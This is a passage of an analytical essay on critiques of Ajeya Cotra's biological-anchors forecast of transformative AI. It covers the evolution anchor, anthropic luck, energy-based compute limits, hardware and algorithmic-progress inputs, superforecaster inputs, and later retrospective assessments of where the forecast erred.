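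This result is narrower than a doubt about "2022 architectures" suggests. It weakens one argument for scaling but doesn't show that the language models of 2022 would stop improving. Those models could already get around part of the memory problem by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. Later experience also counts against her doubts. Looking back in 2026, Astral Codex Ten credited Cotra with having "nailed the scaling hypothesis", the idea that larger networks with more training keep becoming more capable. But models can improve for years and still fall short of general intelligence, so the doubt about 2022 architectures is now less likely to be right but hasn't been refuted.

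### Fifty per cent, ten or five

A commenter on LessWrong thought Lin's critique was important but saw no way to answer it except by comparing intuitions. The critique centered on the possibility that the brain has some special ingredient outside the space of current algorithms, which researchers would also fail to find by imitating evolution. The commenter thought Lin put the probability of this at about 50%, while Cotra put it at 10%. The commenter considered even 5% generous, given the history of AI and what was known about the brain.

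Lin accepted this description of the disagreement. She said one of her main points was that the amount of "special sauce" is a free parameter in any forecast of this kind, and that uncertainty about it may dominate the debate. People who think a large amount is needed may be basically unmoved by the rest of Cotra's calculation. Lin wanted more research on how to estimate the amount.

Cotra set aside a 10% probability that none of the six anchors in her model would be enough computation. If the anchors keep their relative weights, changing that 10% multiplies every probability on the curve by the same factor.

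| Chance that no anchor is enough | TAI before 2050 | TAI before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 82% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 47% | 78% |
| 50% | 26% | 43% |

With 50%, the forecast does not reach its median this century. The near-term forecast changes much less. Cotra's model reaches a 10% chance of TAI in 2031, and the lower probabilities delay that to around 2036. Someone who accepts Lin's figure would therefore still have reason to prepare for TAI in the next fifteen years, but would lose most of the support for Karnofsky's limit for 2100.

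The commenter's 5% adds only a few percentage points to Cotra's figures. Doubting that computation is enough could lower the forecast far more than being sure of it could raise it.

### A search that nobody knows how to set up

Cotra's 90% confidence rests partly on the fact that evolution produced human intelligence, so researchers could in principle repeat the process if every cleverer method fails. Lin listed three things they would need besides the computation for the animals' brains: an environment complex enough to stand in for the Earth, a space of possible brain designs to search, and simulated bodies with senses and limbs to connect the brains to the environment. According to a 2023 draft by Ahuja and Schmidt that collects criticisms of the evolution anchor, she did not expect the environment to be a technological obstacle, given the state of virtual reality, though it might take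 up a significant share of the computation.

She was much more worried about the space of designs. Brains have more complicated wiring than the networks of 2020, with signals running backwards as well as forwards. The rules for how a brain's state changes also seem more complicated, and its structure can change during an animal's life, whereas designers usually fix an artificial network's structure before training. Researchers might search too narrow a space and leave out whatever makes brains work, but a space broad enough to be sure of including it may be too large to search.

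One way to get an upper limit, which Lin considered, is to try every design in the space. A simple calculation shows how quickly that becomes impossible. Suppose a design depends on n yes-or-no choices, and testing it takes one human upbringing, or 10^24 FLOP by Cotra's count. Then

total FLOP = 2^n × 10^24

Fifty-six choices is very few for something as complicated as a brain, yet the total is already about 7 × 10^40, nearly the whole of the evolution anchor. With 100 choices it is 10^54.

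Evolution kept changes that helped and built on them rather than trying every design, and researchers could do the same. But this works only if a path of small improvements that selection can detect leads from simple designs to good ones. Such a path evidently existed for evolution, at least on Earth, but nobody knows whether one would exist in a design space that researchers have invented.

In another forum discussion, a commenter distinguished two meanings of rerunning evolution. One is a faithful simulation of what happened, which would take far more computation than Cotra's anchor allows, and nobody knows how to set up its starting conditions. The other is an artificial world of simulated animals whose neural networks learn by existing methods. Evolution's total computation might be enough for that, but the commenter saw no clear reason to think it would produce TAI. Evolution's success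 is evidence that the faithful simulation would work, but Cotra's figure covers at most the artificial world.

### Where the figure for evolution comes from

One of the three factors in Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is the time since the first neurons. She measured it from the date when animals diverged from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

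She started her count of the animals with nematode worms. Estimates of their number run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she used the middle value, 10^21. At 10,000 FLOP per second each, they perform 10^25 FLOP per second. Seven billion people, at 10^15 each, perform 7 × 10^24, so today's smallest and largest nervous systems contribute about equally. But for most of history there were far fewer people, or animals like them, while the number of worms has probably stayed similar. She therefore treated the average ancestor as something like a nematode.

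These numbers are all rough. The range for the worm population alone can make the result ten times larger or smaller. The figure for people is included only as a check.

Cotra also gave reasons why an engineered search should need less computation than evolution used. Animal populations grow as large as their food supply permits, even if a smaller population could evolve intelligence. Luck often decides which animal survives, so natural selection is a noisy test of ability, whereas researchers could test directly for the behaviour they want. She expected some machine-learning researchers to argue that TAI would need substantially more computation than evolution did, but she disagreed.

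Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By Cotra's count, evolution used that much computation in about two seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt found this comparison so strange that they doubted whether FLOP are a sensible unit for measuring evolution. But it could equally support Cotra, who had used a similar comparison with AlphaStar to argue that evolution's total was very likely more than enough. If two seconds' worth of evolution's computation can produce GPT-4, human engineers use computation far more efficiently than evolution did. Someone could therefore doubt the unit and still be confident that evolution's total is an upper bound.

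### The missing world

The forecaster Nuño Sempere accepted Cotra's count of neurons but objected in 2022 that a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings, because what a neuron does depends on what the animal sees and touches. A simulated worm would need simulated soil, just as AlphaGo's training had to keep track of the Go board as well as run the network.

Sempere took this seriously because he found the evolution anchor persuasive. He thought that rerunning evolution would very probably produce something as intelligent as people, so the anchor had given him a reason to expect AI this century that did not depend on trusting current methods. He did not know how large the omission was, and thought it could be trivial if a world like the computer game Minecraft were enough, or enormous if the whole Earth had to be simulated in fine detail.

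Cotra had considered this problem in the report. Supplying text and images took almost no computation, and running a video game took roughly as much as running the AI player. She expected the model to account for most of the computation even in richer environments, but was not confident. Critics thought her reasoning applied better to the other anchors, which assume training much like today's, than to the evolution anchor.

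The answer depends almost entirely on how detailed the simulated world has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt used Sempere's examples to work out the two cases below that need the least computation, assuming that the necessary hardware runs at full speed for the whole of evolutionary time. A commenter on the EA Forum worked out the two in the middle. The last comes from the blogger Meandering Moose, who argued that the simulation should go down to molecules because evolution changes DNA.

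| Simulated environment | FLOP over evolutionary time |
|---|---|
| A world like Minecraft | 5 × 10^27 |
| An atmosphere as detailed as in current climate simulations | 4 × 10^29 |
| One high-end graphics card for every 10-metre square of the Earth | 5 × 10^40 |
| One modest graphics card for every worm | 10^48 |
| Every atom in 10 billion people, multiplied by a million for everything else | 10^60 |

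The two that need the least computation make no difference to a total of 10^41, and using a graphics card for every square increases it by about half. The commenter who suggested the graphics cards thought the squares would be detailed enough, because the simulation could concentrate computation where the animals were and use a planet smaller than the Earth. Sempere was unsure about dividing up the world, since animals and weather move between squares and the computers would have to keep the squares consistent with each other.

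The figure for atoms is very unreliable. It allows one FLOP to simulate an atom for a second, which Ahuja and Schmidt thought much too low because atoms affect one another. They also considered the factor of a million arbitrary. Still, it is fair to ask which parts of life count as computation. One of Sempere's readers pointed out that organisms solve difficult problems without neurons. An immune system, for instance, learns to recognize new infections. If such processing contributed to the evolution of intelligence, a simulation that computes only what neurons do will leave out part of the process.

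Another reader thought evolution's total computation might be enough for a different approach, such as having an AI play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Simulating the environment would take little computation. However, evolution never produced intelligence that way, so we can't infer from its success whether the method works.

Ahuja and Schmidt met the same difficulty when they tried to improve on Sempere's estimates. They spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve. They could leave out molecules, shrink the planet and skip long periods when nothing relevant happened, but each simplification required them to guess which parts of history had mattered. They gave up partly because the result would have been based on their speculation about what might be enough rather than on what evolution did.

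That is a serious problem for the ceiling. A complete simulation would reproduce evolution's success but may take vastly more than 10^41 FLOP, while a simulation within that limit is not guaranteed to succeed. Cotra's defenders can reply that engineers would still search far more cleverly than evolution did. They may well be right, but the evidence from worms does little to support that judgement about engineers.

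### Was evolution lucky?

Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, raised a different problem in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Suppose evolution runs on many planets and produces intelligence on only a few. Everyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on one of those few, so their planet's history makes it look easier than it is. If evolution uses 10^41 FLOP on each planet and succeeds on one in a million, a developer who uses 10^41 FLOP should expect to fail. Erdil first suggested dividing the estimate by the probability of success, which could be almost any small number.

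One commenter replied that this was too pessimistic. Running N separate searches and keeping the best result helps much less than running a single search N times longer, because the long search can build on what it has already found. A developer who can run one long search would therefore need less than N times the computation.

Erdil then estimated how much less, using a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In this model, intelligent life needs several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are N hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T^N, as long as T is short. With ten hard steps, doubling the time therefore makes success about a thousand times more likely.

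Erdil took from Hanson's model a chance of about 10^−20 that a given planet produces a civilization able to spread through space within ten billion years. To make success likely, evolution would need more time by a factor m, where

m^N = 10^20, so m = 10^(20/N)

If the computation grows in step with the time, Cotra's anchor grows by the same factor.

| Hard steps | Factor | Evolution anchor becomes |
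|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 FLOP |
| 3 | 5 million | 5 × 10^47 FLOP |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 FLOP |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 FLOP |

Erdil used about ten hard steps and concluded that luck might add only a factor of 100. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson estimated about six steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve, and that Erdil thought the correction was probably within six orders of magnitude. The correction is largest when there are few hard steps, because a modest amount of extra time cannot make one extremely improbable event likely.

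Even these figures are probably too high for AI. The hard steps may include the origin of life or of complex cells, which AI researchers don't have to repeat. They need to worry only about luck that came after the first neurons, which is where Cotra starts counting.

The timing of evolution suggests that evolving human intelligence did not take much luck. In Hanson's model, planets where intelligent life evolves tend to show roughly equal gaps between their hard (very unlikely) steps, even if some steps are much harder than others, and a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions more years, but the change from apes to humans took only a few million, far too short to look like a hard step. Erdil calculated that it would look like one only if there had been about a hundred hard steps, which does not fit how long other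 stages took, such as the evolution of multicellular life.

Intelligence evolved separately in several groups of animals, so it is unlikely to have needed extraordinary luck. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that the last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived about 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still developed memory, tool use and large central nervous systems. Crows and elephants also became clever independently.

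This evidence is limited because all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, along with any other undetected advantage that ancestor had, and none of them went on to develop science. Octopuses may have a kind of intelligence that would never evolve into human intelligence. Still, the argument makes it hard to defend a very large correction for luck after the first neurons evolved. Erdil remained unsure and said he was confused about how to reason from the fact that observers exist at all.

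A commenter rejected the anchor for a different reason, arguing that a theory based on evolution's computation fails to explain why deep learning works so well with far less computation. Erdil replied that Cotra used the figure as an upper limit. Training runs had grown by six or seven orders of magnitude in ten years, and he did not think their results were strong evidence against a requirement near 10^40 FLOP.

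### An estimate from sunlight

Erdil also checked the size of Cotra's number without relying on a count of worms. Computation uses energy, and Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. The Earth's energy supply therefore limits how much computation could have taken place on it.

By Ahuja and Schmidt's account, the Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^−23 joules, so the limit is about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil reduced this by roughly eleven orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is a hundred times warmer than space, each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, living things compute far less efficiently than physics allows, and evolution uses only a small part of the energy. That leaves 10^36 FLOP a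 year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Erdil meant this limit to be generous, yet it is only 10,000 times Cotra's figure, so Cotra is unlikely to have undercounted the processing in animals' brains by much more than that. But this does not answer Sempere's objection, because a computer may need far more energy to simulate a process than the process itself used. The Earth's energy supply therefore does not limit how much computation simulating the Earth would take.

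Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten Erdil's limit during a two-month mentorship programme in 2023. They assumed that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the Earth does on average, since much sunlight bounces off or warms the air. They therefore replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of a human body in one version and of a human brain in another. Their upper limits were 2 × 10^40 FLOP for the body and 6 × 10^40 for the brain, both slightly below Cotra's 10^41.

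Their inputs do not give these results without further reductions. A person uses about 100 joules per second, so if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, that is 10^13 FLOP per joule. The Earth takes in 4 × 10^33 joules of sunlight over a billion years, which at that rate would give 4 × 10^46 FLOP, about two million times their upper limit for the body. A reduction of that size could be justified, because plants capture only a small part of the sunlight and animals get only a small part of that. But the result then depends mostly on the reduction, which their draft does not explain.

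Even if Ahuja and Schmidt's result is right, it changes little, because a fivefold cut is less than one order of magnitude and the evolution anchor has only a tenth of the weight. Their best guesses would matter more than their upper limits. These were about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37 FLOP, both below the median of Cotra's long-horizon anchor. If evolution used so little, training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting months or years could take more computation than evolution did, and Cotra should have moved much of the long-horizon anchor's probability to lower requirements. Ahuja and Schmidt did not draw this conclusion, and warned that the conversion from energy to FLOP might be "fundamentally flawed". They labelled their summary on the EA Forum an unpolished draft.

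### What a higher ceiling does to the forecast

Karnofsky had told Yudkowsky that the evolution anchor alone implied about a 50% chance of TAI this century. The model gives this anchor a weight of 10%, so it contributes about five percentage points to the 78% probability for 2100 and almost nothing to the figure for 2050. Raising the anchor by six orders of magnitude, to include the computation needed to simulate an environment or to correct for luck, would therefore lower the 2100 figure to about 73% and leave the median unchanged.

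Hobbhahn's proposal to cut the anchor's weight to 3% has a small effect in the other direction. Splitting the freed 7 percentage points among the other five anchors in proportion to their weights raises the chance of TAI before 2050 from 47% to about 51%.

The EA Forum commenter who had proposed a graphics card for every square made much the same point to Sempere, arguing that raising the anchor would hardly change the spreadsheet's result and that the exact cost of rerunning evolution did not matter because nobody would actually pay for it. Another participant objected that this changed the subject. Sempere had asked whether the anchor was a sound upper limit, and the commenter had first defended it as one and then called it unimportant. The commenter admitted not having realized that some people relied on the anchor so heavily. Karnofsky was one of them, since he used it in his case for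 2100.

The ceiling also matters to forecasters who use it to decide how widely to spread their estimates. In another discussion, someone asked what would change if evolution had needed 10^60 operations instead of 10^43. The reply was that if the ceiling is twenty orders of magnitude above current training runs, a typical order of magnitude gets about 5% of the probability, and if it is forty above, about 2.5%. A forecaster who reasons this way would halve the chance of TAI within the next few orders of magnitude. Cotra's forecast is less sensitive to the ceiling because most of her weight is on anchors that don't use evolution's total.

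She did, however, use evolution to justify putting only 10% on the possibility that every anchor is too low. Lin's objection would change that 10%, because it applies both to the neural-network anchors and to the evolution anchor, which serves as the fallback. An objection that only raised the evolution anchor's estimate of the computation needed could leave the 10% unchanged if the other anchors still looked sufficient.

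Sempere thought most readers should change their views only slightly. He suggested an adjustment of about 0.1% for someone who kept careful track of their forecast and gave evolution little weight, and up to 10% for someone who had relied on Cotra's report more than on Open Philanthropy's other reports. He added that anyone who had relied mainly on the evolution anchor might need to change their views much more.

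## How much does the date depend on guessed inputs?

The evolution anchor hardly affects Cotra's median. The speed at which computation becomes affordable affects it a great deal. Suppose the largest training run anyone can buy today is ten orders of magnitude too small. The wait is

years = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ growth in orders of magnitude per year

The growth rate is the sum of Cotra's three trends, in spending, computing prices and algorithms. In her forecast for 2025 to 2050 it averages roughly 0.33 orders of magnitude a year, which would close the gap in about 30 years. If better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine or ten months, instead of every two to three years, that alone would raise the rate to 0.6 and close the gap in about 17 years.

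A mistake about the requirement changes the date less than a mistake about a growth rate, which compounds every year. If the gap is eleven orders of magnitude instead of ten, the wait grows by three years at the slower rate and by less than two at the faster one.

Cotra knew these were her weakest inputs. In passages Hadshar quotes, she called her hardware forecasts the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken" and said she had not read the chip industry's own forecasts or interviewed a hardware expert. She had spent even less time on algorithms.

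### One number for each trend

Matthew Barnett thought Cotra's report was the most useful he had seen on AI timelines. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, he mainly argued that she had entered a single guess for each of the three trends in prices, algorithms and budgets. Her final forecast therefore reflects her uncertainty about the compute requirement but not about those trends, which makes the curve with its median in 2052 too narrow.

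As the example above shows, entering a single guess can hide the chance of an early date. Someone who thinks 0.33 and 0.6 are equally likely might enter the average, 0.465. The calculation then gives about 21 years for the gap to close, with no chance of it closing in the first 20. But by that person's own beliefs, there is a 50% chance that it closes within 17 years.

Barnett also thought Cotra too optimistic about hardware. She assumed the price of computation would halve every two and a half years for the next fifty years, but one analysis of the previous decade had found that it halved about every three and a half. He gave only a 20% chance that the trend would speed up and stay fast for decades. At the slower rate, computation becomes about 140 times cheaper by 2050 instead of 1,000 times. This delays the median date by only three or four years, because the other trends are moving so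 fast by then.

The slower rate does more to weaken claims about the end of the century. Karnofsky had argued that the highest compute requirements would probably become affordable by 2100, and Barnett replied that this followed mainly from the assumption about prices. Under Cotra's own conservative settings, nobody can afford anything close to evolution's total compute by 2100. Before 2020 Barnett had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report did not change his mind.

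One reader pointed out that a wider distribution has more probability at both ends, so Barnett's main contention should have made him think TAI by 2030 was more likely. The reader also suspected that specialized chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic would make the price of AI computation fall faster than that of computation in general, at least for some years.

Another person, who worked in a field close to chip manufacturing, gave a reason to expect the opposite. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. A factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, and if both trends continued, a single factory would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080. Someone replied that each factory also produces more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. Higher output can offset the rising cost only as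 long as the world can afford at least one of the newest factories.

### What if hardware stopped improving?

Dan Luu, a technology blogger who had worked at Google, examined the same input in 2022, in an appendix to a post grading the predictions of well-known futurists. By his scoring, the best of them was right about 10% of the time. He concluded that Open Philanthropy's forecasting methods were no better than the futurists'.

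Luu's main evidence was how much hardware prices affected Cotra's probability of TAI by 2100. The model gives 34% if FLOP per dollar stops improving after 2025, and 88% if computation is unlimited and free. Luu thought 34% was too high, barring a strong case for it, and 88% too low. Cotra expected FLOP per dollar to improve by six orders of magnitude and treated four as conservative, but Luu saw no support for either number. He wrote that an honest guess of 80% would deserve more trust than the same figure from a model whose most important input was also a guess.

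The highest result, 88%, is close to the maximum of 90%, since Cotra gives a 10% chance that none of her anchors is enough. The lowest, 34%, comes from the other two trends. If the largest economy is worth $200 trillion in 2100, her spending ceiling is $2 trillion, which buys almost 10^30 FLOP at 2025 prices. Better algorithms make that equivalent to at least a hundred times as much compute. This is enough for most of the range of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have a quarter of the weight, and for the lower parts of two others.

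An early version of Luu's post mistakenly gave 34% as the probability after a 144-fold improvement in hardware, so a further sixfold improvement seemed to raise it to 52%. The 34% was for no improvement, and reaching 52% takes about a thousandfold improvement. A LessWrong commenter, who disclosed that he was married to Cotra, traced the mistake to a misreading of an earlier analysis by nostalgebraist. Luu corrected the post and called the error fairly major, though he did not think it affected his conclusion.

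The commenter also disputed that hardware was the most important input. He pointed out that each order of magnitude in hardware adds about six percentage points to the probability, which is unsurprising when the anchors span more than twenty orders of magnitude. Going from 34% to Cotra's 78% takes seven, and he did not think anyone was that uncertain about hardware, because physics limits the best case and ordinary technological progress limits the worst. He added that the change would have little effect on a forecast for the next ten or twenty years. He is right about the near term, but Luu was discussing 2100, and an estimate of "about 80%" is not firm if changing one guess can cut it by more than half.

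### Sixteen years earlier

Marius Hobbhahn modified Cotra's published code. He had meant to enter the result for the Future Fund's prize. His best-guess median was 2036, sixteen years earlier than hers.

The table shows what he changed. The last column gives a rough calculation of what each change would do by itself, using Cotra's formula and trends.

| Input | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn (2022) | Effect on the median |
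|---|---|---|---|
| Computation the model performs, compared with a brain | 10 times as much | A third as much | 8 to 10 years earlier |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 7 or 8 years earlier |
| Lifetime, short, medium and long anchors | 5%, 20%, 30%, 15% | 10%, 24%, 35%, 17% | 2 to 4 years earlier, with the next row |
| Genome and evolution anchors | 10%, 10% | 1%, 3% | |
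| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | About 1 year later |

The effects overlap, so they do not add up exactly to sixteen years. The first effect is so large because a smaller model also needs fewer training examples. Hobbhahn's model performs about 30 times less computation than Cotra's, and by Cotra's formula, training it takes about 500 times less computation.

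The anchor weights, which forum readers had argued about most, account for only a small part of the difference. The three anchors with the lowest requirements together have 35% of the weight in both versions, so the median still falls within the medium-horizon anchor. The weights matter more for early dates. Hobbhahn's version reaches a 10% chance in about 2025, mostly because he doubled the weight on the lifetime anchor and lowered the other requirements. It reaches 75% in 2052, the year Cotra's reaches 50%.

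He published two other versions. A more aggressive one, with 40% of the weight on the short-horizon anchor and 16% on the lifetime anchor, had a median of 2032. The one closest to his own views at the time had a median of 2041, because he allowed for wars, pandemics, economic crises and other things the model leaves out. All of these dates estimate when developers could afford the computation. He guessed that it might take up to four more years for them to build the system and for it to affect the economy.

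Hobbhahn insisted that he had collected his disagreements before seeing whether they made the date earlier or later. His slower price trend supports this, since it makes the date later. By December 2023 he thought even his aggressive version was too slow, and his own median date was 2030 or earlier.

Like Barnett, he thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for the trends. But when the two changed the inputs to match their own judgement, one got a later date than Cotra and the other got a much earlier one.

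### Forty years later

The largest change in the other direction came from a forecasting tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity's survival. Of these, 89 were experts on such threats and 80 were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of the questions were close enough to Cotra's inputs that *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) put the answers into Cotra's spreadsheet. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three main questions.

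| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2025, revised in 2022 to 3.8 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

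(Cotra's spending in fact doubles every two years until 2040 and more slowly after that. Hadshar used 2.5 years for the whole period, and Cotra agreed that one figure was reasonable.)

With the superforecasters' medians the model's own median moves to about 2090. Hadshar also ran it with the ends of their 90% ranges.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2050 |
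| Superforecasters, most favourable to early TAI | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, least favourable to early TAI | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Spending made the most difference. A cost that starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years reaches only about $300 million by 2050, less than a third of what Cotra expected developers to spend in 2025. Many of the superforecasters had estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor, while Cotra had worked backwards from how much a company or government might pay for a transformative system.

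Some of the other differences come from what the tournament asked. It asked for a chip's retail price at release, but large companies pay a third to a half of that. It also asked how quickly algorithms would improve at one image-recognition test, whereas Cotra expected slower progress on anything as broad as TAI. Hadshar found that adjusting for this hardly changed the result.

No question in the tournament dealt with the compute requirement, so a commenter on the EA Forum thought the exercise had left out the input that matters. He replaced Cotra's estimate of it with one he found reasonable, kept her other inputs, and got a median of about 2030. Hadshar agreed that the compute requirement was more subjective and mattered more, but replied that the other inputs still make a large difference for many views about it. Their changes to the inputs moved the model's median across a range of sixty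 years without changing its structure.

The superforecasters would not have endorsed 2090 either. Asked directly, they gave TAI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model gives 35% with their inputs. Their direct answers were not very consistent, though. Hadshar defines TAI here as economic growth above 15% in a year, and the superforecasters gave that a 3% chance by 2100, which is lower than their figure for 2070.

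The superforecasters' predictions about computation soon looked too low. By July 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run to date was already higher than their median for the end of 2024, and its estimate of FLOP per dollar was above their 90% range. Cotra's revised figure for FLOP per dollar was also too low, but closer. It was too early to tell whose forecast for the cost of the largest run was better, since Cotra's $1 billion was still more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate.

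In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute later graded the first 38 questions with known answers and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

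These results concern what AI can do rather than what computation costs, so they don't show how accurate the inputs in the table were. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical member of each group did no better than simply extending the current trend. That is mildly encouraging for Cotra, whose model mostly extends trends. But a forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend and for how long, and Cotra chose badly in one case.

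### Which trend did Cotra misjudge?

By February 2026 Scott Alexander thought most of the debate about timelines was over dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In his post on Astral Codex Ten he asked how the report's date could be about twenty years too late when its disputed assumptions had mostly held up. He attributed most of the error to algorithmic progress and the rest to the growth of computation.

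He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox for a related model. Tom Davidson had updated Cotra's model in 2023 to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the inputs of both models with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans. Cotra's and Davidson's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. They had left out the length of training runs, which also grew. They had assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's figure was 200%.

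Altogether, Alexander wrote, they expected effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. The 10.7 is the product of 3.6 for computation and 3.0 for algorithms, so 3.6 appears twice with different meanings. On a logarithmic scale, the mistake about algorithms makes up roughly three quarters of the shortfall:

log(3.0 ÷ 1.3) ÷ log(10.7 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 0.77

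This supports Alexander's remark that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close, but it does not fully explain the date. If effective computation had grown 3.6-fold every year from Cotra's starting point in 2025, it would have reached her median requirement in about 2038. Her model gives 2052 because she expected growth to slow. From 2025 her three trends multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year, and less once spending reaches its ceiling. Data up to 2025 cannot show whether she was wrong about that slowdown.

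When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030. A rough calculation for Cotra's model gives about the same date. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020, her 2025 training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. Her median requirement is five and a half orders of magnitude higher, and effective computation that grows 10.7-fold a year would close that gap in a little over five years.

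Getting this result in her spreadsheet also requires raising the limits on how far algorithms can improve. Cotra allowed the long-horizon requirement to fall by a total of four orders of magnitude by 2100, and she set smaller limits for anchors with lower requirements. She had told Filan that she made these limits up, and they hardly mattered at the rates of improvement she assumed. At the measured rate of threefold a year, algorithms would reach the four-order limit by 2028, and the spreadsheet would allow no further improvement.

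Cotra started from the computer-vision study *AI and Efficiency*, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for TAI, because it has no narrow test with a clear score that researchers can work on directly. Alexander thought the study had misled her. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks, and is slower on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the possible gains. About a third of the error came from her adjustment and the rest from the study.

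Other forecasters made smaller mistakes in the same direction. Epoch AI's first estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress from historical data, in December 2022, was already much higher than Cotra's. The most recent measurement is higher still, and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and compares its result with the standard estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) of about threefold a year.

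| Estimate | Time to halve the requirement | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1.6 years | 1.5 times |
| Hobbhahn, 2022 | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| *AI and Efficiency*, unadjusted | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI, December 2022 | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 7 or 8 months | 3 times |
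| MIRI, December 2025 | 2 to 3 months | 16 to 60 times |

The last two rows differ partly because Ho and colleagues and MIRI measured different things. Ho and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2023 and looked at pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. MIRI included the later stages of training and drew its trend through the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation. It describes this as "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the computation needed to match an existing result falls. Developers who are catching up can copy methods and train on the output of stronger models. Cotra needed to estimate progress toward a level of ability that no model had reached, where developers can't do this, so the higher figures would probably make her forecast too early. Six years after the report, this input, which contributed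 most to the report's error, still has the widest range of measured values.

None of the early critics had made algorithmic progress their main target. Nostalgebraist had argued that the whole model added little to its assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and denser chips, would continue. Alexander thought he was wrong about Moore's law but broadly right, because a complicated model had turned out to depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist had mentioned the algorithm forecast almost as an aside. Alexander gave more credit to Hobbhahn, who had expected faster algorithmic progress and had also explained why the danger was hard to see in the model. If Cotra had entered a range for each trend, a formal test might have shown her which guess would throw the forecast off most if it were wrong.

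### What about the horizons?

Alexander also thought recent evidence had ruled out the short-horizon anchor. The research group METR measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that AI systems can complete. By his account, systems had mastered tasks that take people seconds, were working through those that take hours, and were close to handling those that take a day. Since they were not yet transformative, a horizon of seconds could not be enough. He thought a horizon of years was unlikely too, because people can split most long projects into shorter pieces.

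This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR's is the length of a task that a finished model can do, while Cotra's is the length of a training example. METR's results are compatible with a model learning to do long tasks mostly from short examples. If anything, they suggest shorter training horizons than Cotra expected, because systems that learned mostly from predicting text now finish tasks lasting hours. But developers have also trained these systems on longer tasks, which may explain some of that ability.

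Alexander's other reason for not worrying about the anchors was that the extreme ones cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days, barely changes the result. A reply on LessWrong compared this to a prime minister whose chief economist forecasts growth of 2.5%, but gives a 10% probability to the second coming of Christ and another 10% to the arrival of generous aliens. The two may cancel out, but the prime minister would wonder about the other 80%. The comparison is unfair to Cotra, because her extreme anchors served as rough bounds and her median didn't depend on them.

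### Did a new method arrive after all?

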